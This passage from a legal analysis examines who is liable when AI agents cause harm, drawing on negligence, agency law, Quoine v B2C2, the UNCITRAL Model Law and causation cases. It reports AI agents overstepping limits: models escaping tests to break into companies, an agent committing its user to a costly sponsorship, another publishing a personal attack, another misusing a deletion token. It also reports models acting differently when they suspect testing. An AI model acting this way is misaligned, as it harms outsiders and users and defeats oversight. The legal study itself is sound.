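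The AISI replays were simulations, so a model that believed it was in a simulation would have been right. Järviniemi and colleagues think their main findings about Mythos 5 hold despite this weakness, because the model seldom reasoned that the results of its own actions were fabricated. They also warn that the findings come from security exercises and may not apply to other work.

### What the excuse of mistake is worth

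A person who harms someone by mistake can often say they would have acted differently if they had known the truth. In negligence law, this excuse helps only if a careful person could have made the same mistake. AISI's replay weakens the excuse before that question arises, because Mythos 5 apparently would have acted the same way if it had known the truth.

The model's developer might argue that the model was misled and that whoever set up the test was to blame. The replays are relevant to that argument. If correct information would have stopped the agent, as it mostly did for Opus 4.7 when the information concerned permission, then the false or incomplete instructions were an important cause of the harm. If the agent would have gone ahead anyway, the way its developer trained it was also a cause. That would not excuse the people who connected the test to the internet, because a harm can have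 more than one legal cause and nobody outside could have been hurt without the connection.

Courts do not usually have evidence of this kind, because nobody can rerun a human employee's decision hundreds of times with one fact changed. The results still depend on where the researchers put the new fact and how they count an attack, so opposing experts could dispute both choices.

### Who might be liable in negligence

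Irregular built the environments in Anthropic's four cases, and according to the AI Incident Database, Meta's test was also run with Irregular. An affected company would want to know who was supposed to check the connection. Anthropic's July report attributes the problem to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Their contract may determine which of them bears the cost, but it does not bind the companies whose systems the agents entered.

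Anthropic had developed the models and was also using them, with instructions it had approved and safeguards it had switched off. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement, which describes English law in general, treats developers of general-purpose models more leniently than careless users. On that approach, Anthropic could hardly blame an unknown user, since it was using the models itself. However, another country's law might govern a claim against a company in San Francisco.

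It would also be hard to argue that no one could have foreseen the harm. A break-in is the kind of harm to expect when a program built to break into computers gets out of its test environment, even though neither company knew about the open connection and Anthropic says its checks before release had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. Anthropic says it could have helped to check every route to the internet beforehand, watch the tests as they ran and review the records more thoroughly. It also thinks clear instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. None of these measures seems very burdensome for a company running such tests. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a statement about engineering practice and not an admission of legal fault.

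A claimant might also challenge how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. The company made two versions. The first practised on some impossible tasks, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The second was trained without those tasks and was penalised for unnecessary clarifying questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, though within the usual variation, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the impossible tasks a mistake, and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour. Whether the choice was negligent depends on what Anthropic knew at the time. It had little evidence then that the tasks helped, and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

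The behaviour in AISI's test was the most alarming, but it probably gives nobody a negligence claim, because such a claim requires damage and AISI knows of none. AISI might still look like the most careless of the testers, since it chose to allow internet access and set a task that could not be solved. It said that it had not anticipated conduct of this extent and severity. The attack by Opus 4.7 was less deliberate, but the company whose records it downloaded may have a claim.

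Testers will find it harder to claim in future that such behaviour surprised them. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. However, the newer Anthropic models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested, so they may behave worse when they don't.

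### Models that are not yet on the market

An injured person who could not prove carelessness would have to rely on product liability. Under the EU's revised Directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting a product into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if it was not already on the market. A developer that runs an unreleased model only in tests has arguably not placed it on the market, but a claimant might say that a company's test is itself a first use in the course of a commercial activity. The developer could answer that testing does not count as such a use, or that the test took place outside the EU. The research model in Anthropic's third case is the clearest example of a model that might fall outside the rules.

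The case of Mythos 5 is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues date its deployment to June 2026, so AISI was testing a model that was already in use. But AISI tested it without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models, and Anthropic could argue that people were entitled to expect safety only from the version with those safeguards. In any case, Mythos 5 was in use too early for the new Directive to apply, and the Directive compensates individuals, whereas most of the known victims were companies.

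The EU's AI Act does not itself give victims compensation, and it also exempts most research and testing before release. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but it is uncertain whether a test that reaches the real world by accident counts as such testing. Negligence claims are therefore likely to be the main route to compensation for the companies whose systems these agents entered, even though the agents were unreleased and, as Anthropic says of models at that stage, their developer did not yet know what they could do.

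## Ireland v Livingston: a human agent given an ambiguous order

Liability for negligence requires carelessness, but the law of agency has an older rule for cases in which perhaps nobody was careless. If someone gives a human agent an ambiguous order and the agent interprets it reasonably, the person who gave it must accept the result. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), which concerned a cargo of sugar.

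### The sugar order

Joseph Livingston, a Liverpool merchant, wrote to George Ireland's firm of commission merchants in Mauritius that they could ship him 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price to cover the sugar, freight and insurance. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them find a suitable ship. The firm could not get the full amount within his price limit and shipped about 400 tons.

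Livingston refused the sugar because he read his order as requiring a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, and this one was too small. The firm had understood that it could buy up to roughly 500 tons and send the sugar as it became available. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, reversed the court below and held that the firm had carried out the order properly. The two courts read the same letter differently, which is good evidence that it was ambiguous.

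In law, the person an agent acts for is called the principal. Under the rule in *Ireland*, if an order can fairly be read in two ways and the agent acts on one reading in good faith, the principal cannot reject the result because he meant the other. Livingston had chosen the words and could have asked for a single cargo, while the firm had only his letter to work from. A New York court restated the rule in much the same terms in *Kinnear v. Powell* (1893).

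The agent's reading must be one the words can support. In an 1851 English case, a principal told his agent to sell goods at a price that would bring in 15 shillings a ton, net cash. The agent sold them for 15 shillings and sixpence with two months' credit, and the court accepted this as a fair reading because the extra sixpence could cover the cost of waiting. But another agent, who had undertaken to sell stock when the market stood at 85 or over, had to sell at 85 and could not wait for a higher price.

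Good faith is harder to apply to software. A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty, so the principal can leave details unsaid and trust the agent to fill the gaps in the principal's interest. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent asked to buy an item for less than $500. It finds the item at $425 and at $450, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. Either purchase fits the instruction, but a human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. A court cannot assess an AI agent's good faith, but it could examine whether the developer or deployer had biased the agent's choices.

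### When the agent should have asked

In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank (No 2)* (1983), the English Court of Appeal limited the rule. Lord Justice Goff accepted that an agent can normally expect to act on instructions without further inquiry. But he thought that if the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the document and there is time, it may well be right for the agent to ask the principal first. He considered this especially true given modern communications, which at the time meant the telephone and telex.

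In *Credit Agricole Indosuez v Banque Nationale de Paris* (2001), decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal, a bank lost a large sum because it had not asked what an unclear clause meant. The clause was in a letter of credit issued by Credit Agricole. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who produces certain documents, and this clause mixed up two kinds. Under the first, Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP) could pay the seller early and recover the money from Credit Agricole later. Under the second, the seller had to wait 180 days. BNP paid out US$1,333,466.64 on the same day that it told Credit Agricole it had notified the seller. The buyer and seller turned out to be conspiring to defraud banks, and Credit Agricole refused to reimburse BNP.

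BNP argued that it had read an ambiguous instruction reasonably. The court thought BNP had probably known that the credit was of the second kind. Even if BNP had not known, and even if it counted as Credit Agricole's agent for this purpose, any reasonable banker would have asked about so obvious an ambiguity, so BNP had to bear its own loss. The bank in the 1983 case had been more careful. It said that it wanted to pay early and did so only after the other bank replied without objecting, as the Singapore Court of Appeal pointed out.

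For AI agents, Goff's limit may matter more than the rule, because an AI agent can send its user a question in a second. The standard is also objective, so it should not help a developer to show that its model failed to detect an ambiguity that a reasonable human agent would have seen.

However, an ambiguity is different from a gap. Livingston's letter could be read in two ways, while the owner in the heating example didn't mention a temperature. An agent that had to ask about every omission would be useless. For gaps, it is more helpful to ask how much an agent may decide alone.

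### Authority in American law, and programs as instruments

American law treats both problems as questions of actual authority, which means what an agent is entitled to do given what the principal has communicated. The American Law Institute, an association of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarised the law in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), which courts often follow although it is not legislation. Under section 2.02, an agent may do what the principal has expressly or implicitly asked for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them when deciding how to act. The principal's actual meaning governs if the agent knows it; otherwise, the test is how a reasonable person in the agent's position would have understood the principal.

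The test applies at the moment of decision, so later events do not affect the result. If frost protection was a sensible reading of "keep the bills down" in January, it remains authorised when a hidden pipe bursts.

The Institute did not think this applied to software, though. In a comment on section 1.04, it wrote that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that programs are instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as if other equipment had malfunctioned. When the comment was written, most programs followed steps that somebody had written out, but the comment's logic doesn't depend on how capable the program is.

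This view can be harder on users than agency law is. A principal can usually disown a human agent's unauthorized act, unless the principal led the other side to believe the agent had authority. Someone whose equipment sends an unwanted acceptance has no agent to disown, and may have to rely instead on the law of mistake, as litigants have done over contracts made by trading programs.

### What remains when the agent has nothing to lose

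In *Ireland*, the House of Lords protected an agent, the firm in Mauritius, from a principal who would not pay it. An AI agent has spent no money of its own and its user cannot sue it, so it needs no such protection.

If a user complains that an agent did the wrong thing, the developer can still use the standard of interpretation to reply that the agent did one of the things the user's words could fairly mean. In Riedl and Desai's courier example, a user who wanted the cheapest service but didn't say so should probably accept paying UPS an extra $20.

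It is difficult to justify going further and putting the developer in the position of the firm in Mauritius, so that the user bears every loss that follows from a reasonable reading. The official report lists *Ireland* under both "Principal and Agent" and "Vendor and Purchaser", and the two relationships impose different duties. A seller who promises 500 tons of sugar and delivers 400 has broken the contract, however scarce sugar was, while an agent who promises only to try may have done everything required. A company that sells subscriptions to an AI agent looks much more like a seller. In the usual legal definition, which Riedl and Desai quote, an agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A software company does not normally agree to that with each customer.

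The reason for blaming the writer of an ambiguous order is also weaker when the writer is a consumer. Livingston was a merchant writing to other merchants, and one more line would have made his meaning clear. A consumer may have bought an AI agent because its maker advertised that it could take a rough idea and work out the details. The maker has then encouraged the vagueness that the user would be blamed for under *Ireland*. The maker can also study how thousands of people word their requests and which wordings end badly, whereas each user knows only their own. It is still fair to expect users to say what they want on minor matters of taste or price, but much less fair to make them pay for an expensive act they had no reason to rule out.

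Outsiders can sometimes rely on the rule too. In the High Court of Australia's *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York paper manufacturer had appointed a Sydney firm as its agent on written terms that required all contracts to "be submitted for approval". When customers sued over a contract the firm had made, the manufacturer argued that it had never approved the contract. The court applied *Ireland* in the customers' favour. It held that even if they had known about the clause, they could reasonably have read it as letting the firm make provisional contracts, which would stand unless the manufacturer objected within a reasonable time. The court upheld an order for a new trial so that a jury could consider the evidence.

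A principal who gives unclear instructions may therefore be bound to people who dealt with the agent on a reasonable reading of those instructions. But this helps only people who relied on the agent's authority, and the neighbour in the heating example did not.

### The Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses a dispute of the kind that agency law was made for. According to a New York Times report from March 2026, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity for him, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent wrote to people involved in the forum, bargained with a Swiss businessman, and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him from the event. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

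Under ordinary agency principles, the agent had no actual authority to make this deal. A general authority covers the usual ways of doing a job, such as writing to organisers and accepting an invitation. Few people would read a request for meetings that mentioned no budget as permission to spend $31,000. Goff's limit would lead to the same result, since Yao mentions no deadline that kept the agent from waiting until Heyneman woke up.

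The organisers could still have argued that, by letting the agent negotiate in his name, Heyneman had led them to believe it could make commitments. That argument would depend on what they knew about the arrangement. Riedl and Desai note that in agency law it matters whether outsiders know that a principal exists and can judge whether to deal with that person, and that computer scientists have largely neglected this question.

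### Sorting responsibility by who chose the means

Yao is more interested in who should answer for the harm than in whether the sponsorship contract was binding. The paper starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of shared planning, in which people act together when their individual plans fit together. Heyneman and his agent had the same goal, but his plan never included reaching it through a sponsorship.

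To make this usable in court, Yao proposes using the agent's log to answer four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set an overall objective? Does a chain of recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that objective to the step? Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? Did the step cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by being irreversible, affecting outsiders or having legal consequences?

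In the Davos case there was an objective, and the sponsorship was an unauthorised means of reaching it. Yao would therefore apply the control test, which American law uses to tell employees from independent contractors. An employer who controls how the work is done is liable for wrongs the employee commits in doing it. Someone who specifies only the result is generally not liable for an independent contractor's wrongs. Heyneman specified only the result, so on this analogy responsibility should fall on the developer or deployer if it let the agent negotiate and agree to payments without a spending cap, limits on its authority or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make payments, he might have to share the blame.

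If the agent has instead adopted a new objective of its own, the user would not be liable and the developer would face strict product liability. Yao compares this to an employee who leaves a delivery round to pursue private business, which the law calls a frolic and for which the employer is not liable. An incident can also change category partway through. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog, so the work began as a delegated task, but Yao thinks the agent moved towards an objective of its own when it wrote the attack.

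Yao and the House of Lords treat vagueness in opposite ways. The Lords required Livingston to accept the sugar because his order left room for interpretation, whereas under Yao's approach Heyneman has a stronger case against the developer because his request left the method open. The two rules are compatible because *Ireland* concerns whether a principal must accept what an agent did for him, while the contractor rule concerns whether he must pay for wrongs done to others. The control test is therefore a poor guide to whether Heyneman owed the organisers 24,000 francs, since an independent contractor with authority to negotiate can bind a client just as an employee can. The test is more useful for deciding whether he could recover his own €4,000 from the agent's developer or deployer.

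The test could also reward careless users. Someone who gives detailed instructions about method looks more like an employer, and might take on more liability than someone who types one line and leaves the agent to run. Yao partly deals with this by counting it against users if they knowingly let the agent run unsupervised. The proposal draws mainly on American law, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it against court decisions.

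### Objections to treating software as an agent in law

Riedl and Desai point out that human agents can lose money or their liberty if they exceed their authority. Agency law works partly because this risk gives agents a reason to read their orders carefully. Agents' liability also gives an injured person someone to sue. The contractor rule is tolerable for victims because they can usually sue the contractor when they cannot sue the client. If the contractor is an AI agent, excusing the client leaves the victim with nobody to sue unless some other rule makes the developer liable.

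The comparison with employees has the same difficulty. Courts made employers liable so that victims could sue someone besides the employee who had injured them. If the employee was on a frolic, the victim can still sue the employee, though not the employer. But the victim of an AI agent's frolic cannot sue the agent or its user, which leaves only the developer, who may be insolvent or have a defence.

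Yao writes that AI systems create a "functional illusion" of shared activity, and does not claim that they are really anyone's partners or employees. Developers and courts can borrow the idea of a reasonable reading, and the duty to ask, without giving software any legal status. But borrowing the rules that release people from liability is dangerous, because those rules depend on the agent being able to answer for what it did.

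In the heating example, this could leave the neighbour without compensation. Under *Ireland*, the owner could hardly complain that frost protection was an unauthorised reading of "keep the bills down", but that does not decide who pays the neighbour. Under Yao's scheme, the owner chose only the goal, so the case would depend on whether lowering the heating in an empty flat was risky enough to require confirmation. Lowering it affected the people downstairs, but any ordinary thermostat setting in a block of flats can do that. If no confirmation was necessary, the developer had no duty to build one in, and the neighbour bears the €26,000 loss unless negligence or product liability law provides another way to recover it.

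## Quoine v B2C2: trading programs in a situation their authors had not foreseen

Someone whose software makes an unwanted contract can try to escape it by proving a mistake. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), five judges of the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whether this argument works when two programs made the contract around midnight with nobody watching. As far as the judges knew, no court had faced the question before. They split four to one. Neither program was an AI agent, but the judges' disagreement is useful for thinking about such agents.

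### A forgotten password and a fallback price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed about 98% of the exchange's market-making orders, the standing offers to buy and sell that let other people trade at any time. One of its programs fetched prices from other exchanges to set these offers. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed several passwords and forgot to update the program, so the program could no longer fetch prices from other exchanges and stopped making new offers to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning, because the alert for such failures was off.

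Over the next six days the number of remaining offers fell. By 19 April there were so few that Quoine's system wrongly flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders on their behalf to buy ether at the best price available.

The best price available came from B2C2, a trading company whose software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best offers on the exchange. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had realised that there might one day be too few offers. Because the software could not run without a price, he gave it a fallback of 10 bitcoin for one ether, after trying higher figures, including 50. The market rate was about 0.04. The programs made 13 trades at roughly 250 times that rate, and B2C2 received about 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin.

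At 6.15 the next morning B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day. Its terms made completed orders irreversible, so B2C2 sued. Quoine pointed to a notice on its website saying it could cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the court held that the notice was not part of the contract because Quoine had not done enough to bring it to users' attention. Quoine's main remaining argument was that the two customers had bought the ether by mistake.

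### When one side's mistake undoes a contract

The doctrine of unilateral mistake applies when one party is mistaken about a fundamental term of a contract and the other party knows or should know it. Singapore law has two versions. At common law, the other party must actually have known of the mistake, although deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowing. The contract is then void, as if it had never existed. The second version comes from equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law. It applies if a reasonable person in the other party's position would have known of the mistake and the other party also acted unconscionably. The contract is then voidable, meaning the mistaken party can have it set aside.

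At common law, a false belief about the background to a deal does not by itself release a party from the contract. In the English case of *Smith v Hughes* (1871), a racehorse trainer refused to pay for new oats because he had thought they were old. Even if the farmer knew of that belief, the trainer was still bound unless the farmer also knew that he thought the contract promised old oats. Singapore's courts have not settled whether equity allows more relief on this point.

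### The majority and the programmer's mind

Four of the judges rejected Quoine's defence. They found that the customers had not been mistaken about a term, because both programs had worked as their designers intended and had produced the contract prices. Their mistake was to assume that the exchange would function properly, which is closer to the trainer's belief about the oats.

The majority also held that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Since nobody at B2C2 had been aware of the trades at the time, the judges looked at what Boonen knew. They asked whether he had written the program knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. The test did not require him to have foreseen the exact error. IMDA's summary mentions only his state of mind when he wrote the program, but the majority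 also considered his state of mind from then until the contract was made. Otherwise, someone who discovered a mistake and left the program running to profit from it could plead earlier ignorance.

Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep his software working. He thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it, and he learned of the exchange's problems only after the trades. His email the next morning came too late to be relevant. Quoine had asked the court to imagine the traders meeting face to face just before the deal, but the majority thought this wholly artificial because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not negotiated a chance to review the results.

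### The dissent and the reasonable trader

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, agreed that the customers had not been mistaken about a term and so could not rely on the common law. He would have let Quoine reverse the trades in equity. His test was whether every reasonable trader who knew what had happened would have seen the trades as the result of a gross error, and B2C2's own email showed that they would.

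Mance objected that the majority's test required Boonen either to predict these particular trades or to believe that every trade at his price must be a mistake. In an ordinary dispute, a court looks at the deal that was made and the state of the market on the day. Mance thought the parties' use of computers, which he called "outworkers, not overlords", was no reason to ignore these facts. Quoine had been careless, but he did not think this justified giving B2C2 such a windfall when the trades could be reversed without harm to anyone else. Reversal may have been less simple than this suggests, because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges, though nobody argued that this prevented it.

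### Choices that nobody wrote down

Boonen had noticed the gap himself and chosen a price to fill it, so B2C2's program did not fill the gap on its own. The majority's method suits a deterministic program like this one, which always produces the same output from the same input. The judges could trace the price to one person and ask why he had chosen it.

It is much harder to decide whose knowledge counts when an AI agent is told to "sell the old stock". The developer trained the model, the deployer wrote its standing instructions and the user typed the request, but none of them chose the price. If a buyer then makes an obvious mistake, a court may find that none of the three knew about it. An operator can set up a language model to give the same answer every time, but nobody would have written that answer, so determinism does not quite separate the trading programs in Quoine from AI agents.

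IMDA's working group considered it an open question whether *Quoine* applies to AI agents. It saw a danger that the people who control an agent could disclaim liability by saying it had behaved unexpectedly. Suppose a selling agent records that a buyer has plainly typed an extra zero, and accepts the order anyway. The buyer would have a good defence if a human sales clerk had done this, but under the majority's method the seller could reply that no human knew. The extended period helps the buyer only if someone at the seller's company reads such records and leaves the agent running. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for computers that might be said to have a mind of their own.

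Mance's method avoids this problem because it does not depend on finding an author. But the working group thought it would reduce commercial certainty, since the outcome would depend on what a court later considered commercially reasonable. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but a price three times the market rate could result from a mistake or a shortage, and a seller who has to decide today whether to ship the goods cannot wait for a court to rule. Mance accepted that certainty matters in commerce but thought justice sometimes matters more.

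For many gap-filling acts, the two methods lead to the same result. If the agent's choice looks sensible, no reasonable trader would call it a gross error, and the contract stands. The methods are more likely to differ when the agent lacked an important fact. Mance's reasonable trader knows what happened, so if an agent sensibly relied on a price feed without knowing it had failed, its user might still be able to escape the contract. A human agent's authority, by contrast, depends on what the agent could reasonably understand when it acted.

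Businesses can avoid some of this uncertainty by agreeing on a remedy beforehand. The working group gives the example of a company that reviews its agents' purchases once a week and negotiates a right to cancel any of them within that week. A large buyer may be able to get such a term, but a consumer probably cannot.

### The UNCITRAL Model Law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that has no legal force until a state enacts it. The UN General Assembly recommended this one to states that December in a resolution passed without a vote, *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). The text covers any computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention, whether or not it is deterministic. Under the Model Law, a contract is not invalid merely because no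 human reviewed it.

Article 7 deals with attribution, or whose action the system's action is considered to be. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, it applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and that person cannot avoid attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. In the guide published with the text, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that this person should be the one with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.

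Attribution does not decide liability, and Article 7 of the Model Law does not cover what the person knew or intended. The drafters considered a rule letting courts infer a person's state of mind from how the system was designed and deployed. They left the matter to judges, so the Model Law does not settle the disagreement in *Quoine*.

Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other party to the contract may not rely on an automated action if, in the light of all the circumstances, two conditions are met:

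- the party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it; and
- the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 is more generous than the law the majority applied in *Quoine*, because the mistake need not concern a term and no one need have acted unconscionably. It is less clear about when the other party must have known of the mistake. If B2C2's knowledge on the morning after the trades counts, it would probably have lost under Article 8. If only its knowledge at midnight counts, the parties would have had to argue about what a company could be expected to know when no one there was watching the trades.

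The first condition in Article 8 raises a problem that also troubled IMDA's group. If everyone should expect AI agents to do surprising things, no user could ever meet the condition. That reading would defeat the purpose of the article, which UNCITRAL says is aimed mainly at AI systems distinguished by their unpredictability. It makes more sense to ask whether the user could have expected the particular action. Article 8 would then differ from negligence, where it is usually enough that the kind of harm was foreseeable.

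Article 8 is optional. Some of those involved in drafting it thought that existing law was sufficient and that a special rule might interfere with it, so the article is in square brackets for states that want one. There is no record of any state having enacted the rest of the Model Law. UNCITRAL's table of enactments, dated 1 September 2026, has no column for it (UNCITRAL, 2026), although a state could have borrowed from it without appearing there. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt several UNCITRAL texts, including this one.

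Businesses can put similar rules in their contracts without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting standard terms for this purpose in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (2026), but the European Law Institute had not approved their May draft.

### Coffee for a festival

Suppose a country has enacted both articles. A café owner tells a shopping agent to "order coffee for the festival weekend", without giving a quantity or price. The café normally buys 10 kg a week at €20 a kilo. The agent looks at ticket sales and orders 60 kg from a wholesaler at the usual price, for €1,200. It rains all weekend, and 45 kg, worth €900, goes stale.

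Under Article 7 the order counts as the owner's, because the owner was using the agent to buy coffee. Article 8 does not help the owner, because the owner could reasonably have expected a large order for a festival and the wholesaler had no reason to think otherwise. The owner would also lose under either approach in *Quoine*, since nobody was mistaken about a term and 60 kg is not an obvious error.

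In a variation on this case, only the price differs. The wholesaler's website shows €5,000 a kilo whenever a coffee is between deliveries, to keep the page online while discouraging orders. The agent, which has no spending limit, agrees to pay €300,000. The owner could not reasonably have expected this, and the wholesaler should have known that no café would knowingly pay such a price. These facts meet both conditions of Article 8, so the wholesaler cannot hold the owner to the order. Mance would reach the same result in equity.

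The owner's position is weaker under the majority's approach. Unlike Boonen, the wholesaler had reason to believe that only a mistaken buyer would accept, but it was trying to deter buyers, not exploit them. The majority might also say that the owner mistakenly assumed the agent would spend sensibly, which is not a mistake about a contract term.

At €60 a kilo, the bill would be €3,600. A poor harvest might explain that price, and the wholesaler could reasonably assume a busy café was willing to pay it. The owner would probably have to pay, and could then try to recover the extra €2,400 from the agent's developer or deployer. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law.

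### People who made no contract

These rules all concern whether one party can hold another to a contract. If the home agent in the heating example had also signed the owner up to an absurdly expensive electricity tariff, Article 8 might release the owner from it. The neighbour downstairs has no contract to cancel, and cancelling the owner's would do nothing about the injured wrist or the wet furniture.

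Article 7 attributes an agent's action to a person, but it applies only to forming and performing contracts, and turning down the heating in an empty flat is neither. Even if a court applied the rule by analogy and treated the agent's choice as the owner's, the neighbour would still need a separate legal ground for making the owner pay.

The majority in *Quoine* could fairly say that the traders had chosen to let programs trade for them and could have negotiated a right to review the results. But the neighbour never agreed to deal with the agent, and had no chance to ask for a temperature limit, a warning or a share of the savings.

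## Home Office v Dorset Yacht: when a later act breaks the chain of causation

The neighbour in the heating example has no contract to rely on, so they would have to sue in negligence. The owner and the developer could both reply that the agent's choice caused the flood. The House of Lords dealt with a similar argument in *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), where seven young offenders committed the later act.

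In September 1962, three officers were supervising a party of trainees from a borstal, an institution for young offenders, on Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour. The officers had orders to keep the trainees under control but went to bed. Seven trainees escaped in the night, set off in a yacht and hit another one, which they then boarded and damaged further. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, which accepted that it would be liable for any negligence by its officers.

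The judges had to decide before any trial whether such a claim was possible, so they assumed the owners' allegations were true. All the escapers had criminal records, five had escaped from borstals before, and there were plenty of boats in the harbour. The Home Office argued that nobody is liable for the wrongs of an adult who is neither their servant nor acting for them. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness, which would probably lead to damage of this kind. A majority allowed the claim to go ahead, holding that the trainees' choices did not free the Home Office from liability.

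### How likely the later act must be

Lord Reid said that if every link between the carelessness and the damage is inanimate, the defendant is liable as long as the damage was of a foreseeable kind. But if one of the links is a human act, it breaks the chain unless it was "very likely to happen". A mere foreseeable possibility is not enough. He pointed out that someone who buys a lottery ticket can foresee winning a very large prize, but nobody would call the prize a natural and probable result of buying the ticket.

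Eleven years later the Court of Appeal questioned this test in *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981). The council broke a water main while replacing a sewer near Hampstead Heath, and the water washed away soil from under Mrs Lamb's house. After her tenant moved out, squatters occupied the house twice and did nearly £30,000 of damage, tearing out the central heating and burning the panelling. The trial judge thought squatters had been reasonably foreseeable but not likely in that part of Hampstead, and so refused to make the council pay for the damage they did.

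All three appeal judges agreed with the result, but for different reasons. Lord Denning thought Lord Reid's test was wrong. An escaped prisoner is very likely to commit a string of crimes, so under that test the Home Office might have to pay for burglaries many miles away. The test also did not fit an earlier case in which a decorator who left a house unlocked had to pay for a stolen bracelet, although a thief was unlikely to walk in. Lord Denning preferred to ask openly who ought to bear the loss. He said that it was Mrs Lamb's job to keep squatters out and that householders can insure against them. Lord Justice Oliver suspected that Lord Reid's test was too easy to satisfy, and that a court might sometimes need to find the later act almost inevitable. Lord Justice Watkins thought reasonable foreseeability would settle most cases, but here he relied on an "instinctive feeling" that the damage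 was too remote.

*Lamb* provides little in the way of a general rule. But Oliver applied his stricter standard to third parties over whom the defendant "has and can have no control", and Denning asked whose job it was to prevent the harm. On both points, an AI agent is much more like the trainees than the squatters. The council had no right even to enter Mrs Lamb's house, whereas a developer or deployer decides which tools its agent can use and can usually switch it off.

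### Free choices, unlocked taps and loaded guns

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré tried to explain why the law treats human acts specially. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by someone who means to cause the harm normally breaks the chain, because we stop looking for causes when we reach a person who chose the result. There are exceptions, such as *Dorset Yacht*, where the borstal officers' job was to stop trainees from making this choice, so the choice could hardly excuse them.

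A gap-filling act would not meet this description even if we treated the agent as a person. The home agent did not know about the pipe and was not trying to flood anyone. The Mythos 5 agent in the UK government's replays comes closer, since it kept attacking a software maintainer after the researchers told it he was real. But choices like that one should not break the chain, because a developer would then be safer from liability the more deliberately its agent did harm.

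The House of Lords took a different approach in a pollution case, *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company, in Abertillery, Wales, kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained into a river. According to Estates Gazette's *Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority*, the tank's tap had no lock, and in March 1995 an unknown person opened it and let everything out. The company said that the stranger had caused the pollution, but the House of Lords upheld its conviction. According to a summary by the environmental-law portal InforMEA, the magistrates should use their common sense about what happens in the area to decide whether the third party's act was ordinary or extraordinary. The company could deny causing the pollution only if the act was extraordinary.

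The unlocked tap is a fair comparison for the token that the PocketOS agent found, which could delete anything and was in a file the agent could read. By April 2026 it was no longer extraordinary for an agent to misuse such a token. However, it would be unsafe to apply *Empress* directly to negligence. The offence in that case did not require negligence, and Lord Hoffmann said that the answer to a causal question depends on the rule under which the court is attributing responsibility. In 2007, in a case about a man who had supplied heroin, the House of Lords said that *Empress* had not laid down general rules of causation for the criminal law.

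American law puts this more simply. Under section 29 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts, defendants are liable only for harm that results from the risks that made their conduct wrongful. Suppose a man hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because she might shoot someone, so he is not liable for the broken toe. Section 34 applies the same limit when an independent act or a force of nature also contributed to the harm. An American court that follows the Restatement therefore doesn't have to decide whether an AI agent is more like a person or a force of nature.

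### Whether an AI agent can intervene at all

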